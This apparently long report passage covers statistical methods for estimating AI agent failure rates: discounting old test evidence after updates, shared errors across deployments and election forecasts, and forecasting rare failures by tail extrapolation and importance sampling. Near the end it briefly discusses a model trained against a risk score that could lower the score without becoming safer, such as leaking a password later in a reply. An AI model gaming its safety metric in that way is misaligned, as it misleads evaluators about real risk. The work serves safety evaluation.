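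Suppose a typical monthly step is 0.3, which multiplies or divides a low failure rate by about 1.35. Then q is 0.09. A test with 100 failures in 10,000 runs would initially give the rate to within a factor of 1.2, but six months later only to within a factor of 4.3. For the refund company's single failure in 100 runs, the factor would grow from about 7 to 11. Ageing therefore adds proportionally more uncertainty to large tests, because small ones were already uncertain.

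The average rate rises too, even though each step is equally likely to raise or lower it. Dividing a 1% rate by 2 removes half a percentage point, but multiplying it by 2 adds a full point. After six months of this drift, the expected failure rate would be about 30% higher.

Zhang and Esposito estimated q from 14 batches of scored interviews, about a fortnight apart. They used a score for reliability instead of a failure rate, but the variance grows in the same way. If D is now the size of a change that would matter to the company, the evidence stops being useful when the variance reaches D², after

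s = (D² − P)/q.

They set D to the largest change they had seen after an update and got about five weeks. They call this figure imprecise, and another product would have its own q. They also derive the best interval between rounds of tests, which is √(2c/(κq)) when each test is precise. Here c is the cost of a round of tests and κ is the penalty for uncertainty. A fourfold increase in q therefore halves the interval.

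Gradually reducing the weight of old results is a form of the same model. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) multiplies the accumulated counts by a discount factor in each period, then adds the new counts, and shows that this amounts to modeling the rate as a random walk. With a factor of 0.9 a month, a six-month-old result keeps 53% of its weight.

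These models assume that changes are small, frequent and as likely to be good as bad. A developer whose system has been improving may want to extrapolate the trend instead. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* accepts this for planning but not for safety decisions.

### Assuming the new version is no worse

Developers usually make an update because they think it is an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, used conservative Bayesian inference to work out what that belief is worth. Suppose the old failure rate is known to be p₀, and the assessor has confidence c that the new rate is no higher. In the worst case, the new rate equals p₀ if the assessor is right and 100% if the assessor is wrong. The average is then

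c × p₀ + (1 − c).

With an old rate of 1% and 90% confidence, that is 10.9%. If the old rate is itself uncertain, and the assessor has a doubt α that it is below a bound b, the worst average becomes

1 − (c − α)(1 − b).

The refund company is 95% confident that its old agent failed less than 3.8% of the time. If it is also 90% confident that the update did no harm, the new agent's worst-case average failure rate is 18%.

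A few fresh tests help enormously, because an agent that always fails cannot pass even one. After n clean runs, the worst average is the largest value, over all rates z above b, of

[(c − α)b(1 − b)^n + (1 − c + α)z(1 − z)^n] / [(c − α)(1 − b)^n + (1 − c + α)(1 − z)^n].

The refund agent's estimated risk drops from 18% to 4.4% after 10 clean runs and to 4.0% after 30. It cannot fall below 3.8%, because the stated beliefs don't include a lower risk for either version.

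Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the seemingly cautious shortcut of using the old system's estimated distribution as the prior for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one. An update might turn a terrible system into a mediocre one that is just good enough to pass the tests, so a clean record would be less reassuring than the old distribution implies. In one of their examples, the worst-case average after 100,000 clean runs is about three times what the shortcut gives.

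Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the method to a self-driving car moving from winter to summer roads. Assuming 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous, they found that a thousand clean winter trips could replace about 120 summer trips. The benefit levelled off as the winter record grew, because winter driving could not show whether summer was safer. They left software changes for later work.

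The main dispute is whether anyone can justify a high c for a language model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers data from earlier versions probably unusable for machine-learning components, because developers cannot explain the models well enough to say what a change did. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares successive models as judges of search results and finds that newer ones lose some abilities their predecessors had. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. A change in formatting alone can stop code from running, so this need not mean that GPT-4 got worse at programming. Because a newer model can be worse at some tasks, the refund company needs confidence about forbidden promises specifically, and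 a better average score on other tasks would not be enough.

### When an update changes behaviour abruptly

Gradually discounting old results works for gradual change, but updates are sudden. Suppose the company checks 1,000 conversations a month, multiplies its old counts by 0.9 each month, and has long seen a 1% failure rate. If an update raises the rate to 10%, the estimate is 1.9% after one month and still only 5.2% after six. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) makes the general point that a model that discounts old data can follow a change only after it has happened. Faster discounting would shorten the lag but discard useful evidence in every month without an update. The five-week figure for the interview agent has the same weakness, since it comes from a handful of sudden changes that the drift model treats as many small ones.

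An alternative is to consider two possibilities, that the old results still apply or that the estimate should start afresh. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026), a method for studying physical systems, compares how well each possibility predicts the new counts. Suppose the refund company considers it equally likely that its old results apply at full weight and that it should start afresh with a uniform prior. It then runs 30 new scenarios once each. With no failures, the probability that the old results still apply rises to 95%. With three failures it falls to 35%, and with five to 3%.

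*Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) extends this idea to systems that can go wrong and later recover. Evaluators then track the probability that the system is working acceptably now, which suits an agent whose developers may reverse a bad update within days.

### Evidence with an expiry date

All of these calculations need someone to notice that the system has changed. *R-BED*, published in November 2026, proposes a register for this purpose. Each entry records the exact model, instructions, tools and data behind a test result, along with a review date, an optional expiry date and the changes that would invalidate it. The evaluator also declares how much the result depends on each component. When a component changes, the default consequences are:

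| How much the result depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

*R-BED* also uses a refund agent as its worked example. A major model update invalidates the one test result that depends critically on the model, while other evidence, such as a test of the payment system's own limits, remains valid. The claim that relied on the invalid result becomes unresolved, and someone has to review the agent's permission to operate. This is stricter than giving old results half weight, because they can no longer justify keeping the agent in service, although they can still inform an estimate.

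The register deals with sudden changes better than a decay rate does, because it reacts to the event itself. But its categories are untested defaults, and many small patches could add up to a large change without triggering anything. It also can't react to updates the supplier doesn't announce, which is a reason to have expiry dates as well. There is little research in this area. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on checking AI agents and similar systems, and only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time.

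### Reuse, down-weight or retest

The company can start by comparing the old test with the new use. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) lists five things that must either match or be covered by a separate argument: the system, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If all five match and the current grader reproduces the original verdicts on a sample of old transcripts, the company can reuse the results at full weight. If the refund rules have changed, it should first regrade the old transcripts under the new rules.

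If the model or its instructions have changed, the company should run fresh tests before choosing a weight. *RADE* (2026) recommends using two test sets after every update, a fixed one and a new one that reflects changes in use. On the fixed set, testers can count how often the two versions produce different outcomes, such as when one answers the customer and the other passes them to a person. Some differences are noise. In one comparison of GPT models cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, repeat runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. If testers still have access to the old version, they should run it twice to get a baseline for this noise.

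The new set can be small if its purpose is to catch a large change. Suppose the company writes 30 new scenarios, runs each once, and decides in advance to discard the old results if three or more fail:

| Failure rate of the new agent | Chance of three or more failures in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 96% |

Thirty runs would almost certainly detect a rise in the failure rate to 20%, with little risk of a false alarm, but they would usually miss a rise to 5%. If fewer than three runs fail, the company can keep the old results at reduced weight and add the new ones at full weight. With the old results at half weight, 30 runs without a failure would lower the estimated failure rate from 2.0% to 1.2% and its upper bound from 5.8% to 3.7%. Using new runs alone, the company would still need 299 without a failure to show with 95% confidence that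 the new agent fails less than 1% of the time.

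## Combining estimates by simulation when errors are shared

After giving its old results half weight and adding 30 clean runs, the refund company estimates that its new agent fails in 1.2% of conversations. That means about 1,200 forbidden promises in a month of 100,000 conversations. The company may also want to know the probability of more than 2,800 in a month, the most its budget can cover. Monte Carlo simulation estimates such probabilities by drawing the uncertain quantities at random many times and counting how often each outcome occurs.

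The simulated range depends on which quantities the company treats as uncertain. If it fixes the failure rate at 1.2% and simulates only the random variation between conversations, 95% of simulated months have between about 1,170 and 1,300 forbidden promises, and practically none exceeds the limit of 2,800. But the company doesn't know the rate that precisely. Its estimate is a Beta(1, 80) distribution, so each simulated month should draw a failure rate from that distribution, then a number of failures at that rate. The 95% range widens to roughly 30 to 4,500, and 10% of months exceed the limit.

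This still leaves out errors that can't be detected from the test results. The scenarios may be easier than real conversations, or the grader may overlook some promises. Suppose the company thinks the true rate has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the tested rate. Multiplying each drawn rate by a random factor with that spread raises the chance of exceeding the limit from 10% to about 16%.

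The company needs a basis for choosing the size of that factor. Election forecasters have the same problem, but they can measure the factor using decades of polls and official results.

### From polls to a probability

In a US presidential election, nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there, and a candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president. *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (Linzer, 2013) turned state polls into a probability of winning. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) extended the method for *The Economist*.

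The first step is to weight polls by size and age. Linzer treats each poll as a random sample, so larger polls count for more. A poll of 600 people has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Linzer also assumes that opinion in each state takes a small random step each day, as in the drift model for failure rates, so older polls carry less information about election day. The election site FiftyPlusOne reduces the weights directly in its 2026 model, by about 3% a day early in the campaign and 14% a day in the last two weeks. A ten-day-old poll keeps about 74% of its weight in early summer and 22% just before the election.

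Some states have hardly any polls. Pollsters surveyed Indiana only six times between May and August 2008, so Linzer's model estimated the trend there largely from the other 49 states. This is partial pooling again, and it works because national events tend to move opinion in every state the same way.

The second step adjusts for each pollster's habitual lean, or house effect. FiftyPlusOne finds that some firms' results are consistently 1 to 4 points more favourable to one party than other firms'. It measures how far a firm's polls differ from the average and treats n/(n + 5) of that difference as the house effect, where n is the firm's number of polls. If a firm has leaned 3 points towards the Democrats over five polls, the model removes 1.5 points. Linzer did not correct for house effects because half the firms active in 2008 had published no more than two state polls.

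Comparing pollsters with one another can't reveal an error that they all make. Heidemanns and colleagues therefore take a third step and add an error term, beyond the stated margin, that can affect all the polls in a state. They correlate these errors across states, more strongly for states that have voted alike and have similar populations, so polling errors in Michigan make polling errors in Wisconsin more likely.

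The last step is to simulate the election many times, each time drawing a result for every state and adding up the electoral votes. A candidate's probability of winning is the share of simulations in which they get at least 270. The state results in each total have to come from the same simulation, because mixing results from different simulations would destroy the correlations between states.

An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. A candidate polls at 52% of the two-party vote in each of three states and loses the election only if they lose all three. If the polling average has a standard error of 2 points, the chance of losing any one state is 16%. The chance of losing all three is 0.4% if the errors are independent, about 3% if they have a correlation of 0.5, and 16% if every state has the same error.

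### How wrong polls usually are

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 state elections between 1998 and 2014. The polls' typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what most stated margins of error imply. Intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 88% of presidential polls, 74% of polls for governor and 73% of Senate polls.

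Part of this error was common to all the polls in an election. It averaged 1.2 points in presidential races, 2.1 in Senate races and 2.3 in races for governor. If the shared error has a standard deviation of s and each poll has a separate error of e, the average of m polls has a standard error of

√(s² + e²/m).

If the error shared by all polls and the independent error in each poll both have a standard deviation of 2 points, one poll has a standard error of 2.8 points, the average of 20 polls has 2.05, and the average of 100 has 2.01. Adding polls reduces only the independent error, much as rerunning the same scenarios eventually stops adding to the effective sample size.

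Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest several causes, including that pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of people and that they use similar rules to guess who will vote, so an unexpected turnout skews all their polls in the same direction. Across all the years, the errors favoured neither party. Forecasters could therefore learn from the record how large a shared error to expect, but not its direction.

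To estimate that size, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted a model in which the polls for each election share an error, and each poll also has a separate error from its sampling and methods. If the poll averages miss the results by more than the separate errors can explain, the model attributes the excess to shared error. Because opinion can also change between a poll and the vote, Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, let opinion drift in their model and treat the election result as an exact measurement of opinion on the last day.

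### Why the 2016 forecasts disagreed

Before the 2016 election, forecasters working from largely the same polls gave Hillary Clinton different chances of winning. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave her 72% and the *New York Times* gave her 85%, according to *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017). Another forecaster, who later wrote about the experience for the Center for Politics, gave her 98%.

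Much of the disagreement came from how much shared error each forecast allowed for. *whats gonna happen between now and november 5* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, identifies this as a key difference between election forecasts in general, along with how much they allow opinion to change before the vote. In 2016 Donald Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points in the popular vote. But the polls erred in the same direction in several close states, and Trump won nearly all of them.

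Trump's victory was 14 times as likely under the forecast that gave Clinton a 72% chance as under the one that gave her 98%, but it doesn't prove that 72% was right. When Heidemanns and colleagues applied their model to the 2016 polls, it still overestimated Clinton in important Midwestern states. The extra error terms made its forecast less certain than one from a simple polling average, but they could not correct the polls.

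A forecast that ignores shared error can also be right by luck. On the eve of the 2008 election, Linzer's model correctly predicted the winner of every state except Indiana, although fewer than 80% of the results fell within its 90% intervals. Barack Obama's lead was large enough that this overconfidence did no harm.

### What the 2024 and 2026 scores can prove

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored daily forecasts of the 2024 presidential race. The main betting markets had average Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. A forecaster who gave Trump about a 59% chance every day would also have scored 0.166, but would have scored 0.35 if Trump had lost, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. The same election result determined every daily score, so months of forecasts provide less evidence than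 their number suggests.

In 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, published these final probabilities and scores:

| Forecaster or market | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score | Chance of a Democratic Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
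| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, so he was scoring a competition he had taken part in. He acknowledges that very small differences in method could have changed the order. With one event in each column, the scores only rank forecasters by how confident they were in the side that won. Morris also wrongly writes that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0. Calibrated forecasts of 79% score 0.17 on average, because 21% of those events don't happen.

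Scoring individual races gives more outcomes, but not many more. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports average scores over 16 races of 0.086 for its own forecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket. Alaska was still undecided, and a Republican win there would have raised the forecasters' score to 0.108, so one race could move a score by more than the gap between the two. The ranking also depends on the date. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign but did better near the end.

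The races also share errors. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) compares polls with results in 27 races for governor and Senate. The polls understated the Democrats' margin in 26 of them, and by about 4 points on average across all 27. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, 26 or more would have gone the same way in only about one election in 2.4 million. An error of 4 points in the margin is about 2 points in a candidate's share of the vote, which is in line with the 1998–2014 record.

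Morris (2026) attributes most of the miss to how pollsters decided who was likely to vote, particularly to methods that relied on past voting. Pew Research Center considers it too early to identify the cause. If Morris is right, the pollsters reached a reasonable sample and then made the same mistake in adjusting it.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that presidential elections are too rare to establish which forecasters are good. Suppose favourites win 80% of the time, and one forecaster always gives them 80% while another always gives them 70%. The expected gap in their Brier scores would reach two standard errors only after about 250 independent elections. State results add data, but *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) found that including or excluding a single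 state could sharply change a calibration curve for the 2020 election.

Forecasts that ignore shared error can be badly overconfident, as the 2016 election showed, but scores from a few elections are not enough to tell whether 79% was a better estimate than 76%.

### Ten uses of one model

AI systems built on the same model can also fail together. Suppose ten retailers each run a refund agent built on the same model, and each agent has a 10% chance of exceeding its monthly limit on forbidden promises. If their results are independent, the chance that at least five exceed the limit in the same month is 0.16%.

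Now suppose the model may have a common flaw, such as giving in to customers who claim that another employee has already agreed to a refund. The flaw is present with probability 20%. If it is present, each retailer has a 40% chance of exceeding the limit, and otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. The overall chance for one retailer is still 10%:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%.

To simulate this, the analyst draws once per run whether the flaw is present, then draws the ten results with the matching probability. Drawing the flaw separately for each retailer would make the results independent again. In general, each run should draw an uncertain quantity once and use that value for everything the quantity affects.

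This example is simple enough to calculate exactly:

| Retailers over the limit | Independent results | Possible common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 62% |
| 1 | 39% | 17% |
| 2 | 19% | 4% |
| 3 or 4 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 or more | 0.16% | 7.3% |

The average number of retailers over the limit is one in both cases. The possible flaw makes it about 45 times as likely that five or more are over the limit, but lowers the chance that at least one is from 65% to 38%. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk for an insurer that would have to pay all ten at once, and overstates it for a supplier that wants to know whether it will get any complaints.

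Because of the possible shared flaw, one retailer's bad month also raises the estimated risk for the others. If the first retailer exceeds its limit, the probability that the flaw is present rises from 20% to 80%, and each other retailer's chance of exceeding the limit rises from 10% to 32.5%. If the retailers' results were independent, that chance would stay at 10%.

The 20% is itself a guess. The next table keeps the 40% chance when the flaw is present and adjusts the chance without it, so that each retailer's overall chance stays at 10%:

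| Probability of the flaw | Five or more over the limit | At least one over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16% | 65% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 61% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 55% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 38% |

Even a 5% chance of the flaw makes a joint failure about 12 times as likely as under independence. Running more simulations doesn't help to choose between the rows, but it does reduce the random noise in the counts, which matters for rare outcomes. With 10,000 simulations, an event with a 0.16% probability turns up about 16 times, give or take 4.

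### Common-cause failures in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem since at least the 1970s, because reactors rely on backup equipment that can fail for a shared reason. A plant may have two emergency generators that each fail to start 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But joint failure could be more likely than that, because the same technician may have serviced both generators incorrectly or both may have contaminated fuel.

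The simplest common-cause model, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each generator's failures come from causes that disable all the generators at once. If each fails with probability Q, the chance that both fail is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]².

With Q at 1% and β at 10%, this gives 0.11%, about 11 times the figure for independent failures. A third generator would lower the chance of losing them all to one in a million if failures were independent, but only to about 0.1% in this model. A generator of a different design, with separate fuel and maintenance, would help more because it would lower β.

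The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every component, when it may disable only some. The binomial failure rate model assumes instead that occasional shocks hit the whole system and that each component then fails with some probability. In the ten-retailer example, the flaw is the shock and the probability of failure is 40%. The alpha-factor model estimates separately how often one, two, three or more components fail in the same event.

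Engineers estimate these fractions from failure records pooled across many plants, since one plant rarely has enough joint failures of its own. Those figures don't apply to AI, because copies of a language model have identical weights and therefore identical flaws, whereas even generators of the same type wear differently. The main reason to expect less than complete dependence is that the retailers' instructions, tools and customers may differ.

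### Learning from past misses

The refund company could estimate its shared error as pollsters do, by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened. Suppose it had forecast a failure rate for each of four earlier releases, and the rates it later measured among customers were 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 3 times the forecasts. If chance variation in the measurements is negligible, the standard deviation of the logarithms of these ratios is 0.74, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of 2.1. This is close to the factor of two in the earlier simulation.

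Four releases are too few to estimate that factor well. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the typical factor runs from 1.5 to about 16. In the simulation for the refund agent, a factor of 1.5 gives a 13% chance of exceeding 2,800 forbidden promises in a month, and a factor of about 16 gives a 33% chance. The company should report both chances along with its central estimate of 16%.

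Few developers have a useful record of past forecast errors, which requires a forecast and an observed rate for the same event, with the same definition and mix of uses. Companies rarely publish both. Developers also fix many of the failures they find before release, so the forecast may describe a version that was never released. The observed failure rate usually comes from a grader, not from an official count as in an election, and if the same grader scored the tests, its mistakes can make a bad forecast look accurate. Past errors may also be a poor guide if releases differ too much, for instance if a new model recognises tests more often than its predecessors did.

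Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that because calibration is so hard to check, forecasters' incentives may affect how much uncertainty they report. Similarly, a developer that wants to release a product has a reason to assume that the errors in its risk estimates are small and independent.

Unlike election forecasters, AI developers don't have to wait four years for the next result. A company that updates its agent every month could have 30 comparisons in two and a half years. If the ratios were as spread out as in the first four releases, the interval for the typical factor would narrow to between 1.8 and 2.7.

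## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

The refund company can count forbidden promises because its agent makes them in about 1% of conversations. It may also worry about a failure it has never seen, such as the agent telling one customer another customer's home address. If that happens once in 100,000 conversations, the company should expect about one case a month. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 test conversations without this failure to rule out that rate.

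Researchers have tried two ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in testing. One is to measure how close each test comes to failing and extrapolate from the tests that come closest. The other is to make failures happen more often than they naturally would, then correct the count for the increase.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

Jones and colleagues use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the bad behaviour. Two queries can both pass a test even when their elicitation probabilities are 1% and one in a billion, and a pass-or-fail result does not show this difference.

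Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a short test can miss. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, first 5 times each and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average failure rate, but they missed many of the prompts that can produce unsafe answers.

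To forecast the most dangerous queries in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and taking the logarithm twice spreads out probabilities close to zero. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the highest score by about the same amount. Jones and colleagues therefore fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. The theory also allows two other patterns, and their argument for this one is partly an analogy with the way language models improve during training.

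Suppose the refund company tests 1,000 messages that try to obtain other people's addresses. One message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these two points, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a division by 1.5. The straight line divides it by 1.5 again for each further factor of ten:

| How rare the message is | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
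|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the one-in-1,000 message had an elicitation probability of 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 message would fall from 13% to 4.4%. At 2%, the forecast would rise to 29%.

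The total risk can be high even if no single message is very dangerous. On this line, if the agent answered each of 100,000 such messages once, the riskiest 1% would produce about five disclosures. The riskiest 1% of the 1,000 test messages would produce about 0.05, so testers who ran each message once would probably see none.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each subject. The researchers used a small sample, usually 100 to 1,000 queries, to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

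Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose one harmful sentence per subject and calculated its probability directly from the model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers. But a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the highest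 probability in the test would remain the highest in use was off by a factor of three on average.

That smaller test took at least a million answers per subject. Testers can save effort by choosing which of the prompts that have passed so far to run again. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to rank prompts that had passed all five initial runs by their risk of failing later, using the prompts' wording and the failures of other prompts. The top 10% of its ranking contained 25% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen, and 19% for a second model. But their automated grader agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 answers, so some of the failures may be false alarms.

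Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, and their test queries came from the same source as the queries they forecast. They also gave no range around each forecast. A range extending a factof of ten either way would have contained the actual result 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, but a developer has no reason to expect the same coverage for another model or kind of failure.

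### Why a forecast can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors come from. Part of each error is noise, because the forecast depends on the ten highest scores in one random sample. With ten scores, this noise also tends to raise the forecast. The usual method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is, on average, somewhat rarer, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. This may help explain why the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low only about a third of the time.

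*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this upward bias favourable to safety. Schwarzer and Niekum now caution against relying on it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the model and the test. A developer who wants a margin can instead add one of known size to an accurate forecast.

The forecast can also be wrong if the scores don't follow a straight line. If they rise faster than the line at high numbers of queries, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high. The shape of the curve varies between models, so two models with the same ten highest test scores can have very different worst cases.

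The largest underestimates can occur when a rare kind of input appears in use but not in the test. Suppose one message in 20,000 asks the refund agent to forward an order confirmation to a new email address, and the agent then discloses the old customer's address half the time. A test of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of including no such request. About five would appear in 100,000 conversations, with a 92% chance of at least one disclosure. Fitting a line to the other messages' scores cannot reveal this weakness, because those scores contain no information about it.

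Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the forecast on 85,601 real user messages to chatbots, all marked as toxic by a moderation system. For eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they measured the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Each forecast used 44 messages. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the highest actual probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

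These factors overstate the usual error because they come from each model's worst deployment size and from a test of only 44 messages. But the error did not shrink steadily as the test grew. For a similar score on the smallest Qwen model, with deployments ten times as large as the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test messages, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The first word of a reply is also a poor measure of harm, so the results are better evidence that the straight line can fail on real messages than of how large the error will be for a serious failure.

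### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test set, measure the error, and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run, the researchers used no safeguard against this and kept the same split throughout. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the forbidden behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a risk score.

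The main experiment was a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts and correcting the forecast without changing the model each cut it by a factor of less than 6.

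Both kinds of training also made the worst leak about 40 orders of magnitude less likely. Leaks that rare have practically disappeared, so an accurate forecast of them is of little use. In a second experiment, where an agent crosses a grid with rare traps, training the agent to play better improved the forecast about as much as training it to be predictable.

The first attempts on the real toxic messages broke the models, which then answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible is a better test of the idea. On the same messages, it cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of new messages.

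Training against a risk score can also teach a model to lower the score without becoming safer. The score in the password game covered only the first word fragment of a reply, so the model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

The largest model trained in the study had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems probably have. Training also requires a deployment-sized set of inputs, which a developer with a small test lacks. The method makes most sense for a developer who can collect one large set now and will need many forecasts from small sets later. It does not protect against kinds of input missing from its training.

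### Sampling failures more often than they occur

Importance sampling doesn't require a guess about the shape of a curve. Evaluators generate answers from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reduce the weight of each failure to match how likely the real model was to give that answer. With k answers x₁ to x_k, the estimated failure probability is

(1/k) × [h(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(x_k)P(x_k)/Q(x_k)],

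where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, P is the probability of the answer under the real model, and Q is its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the refund agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disclosing an address in reply to a particular message. In 500 ordinary runs, there is a 95% chance of seeing no disclosure, and a single disclosure would give an estimate 20 times too high. Now suppose an altered agent discloses the address in 20% of its answers, and each of those answers is 2,000 times as likely from the altered agent as from the real one. In 500 runs it makes about 100 disclosures, and each counts as 1/2,000 of a failure:

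100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1/10,000.

The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.25 million runs to match it.

This example is an ideal case because all the failures have the same weight. In practice the weights vary, often enormously, and the gains are smaller. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered five open-weight models by shifting their internal activity towards harmful answers. They tuned each altered version to stay close to the original, which keeps the weights more even. On 313 harmful requests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They report that 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

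The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. The ordinary estimates came from 10,000 answers per request, which would contain only one failure on average if the true rate were 1 in 10,000. The exact 95% interval for one failure in 10,000 runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary estimates are less reliable at low probabilities, so agreement with them is only weak evidence of accuracy there.

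The same experiment shows why a single answer per request is a poor safety test. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

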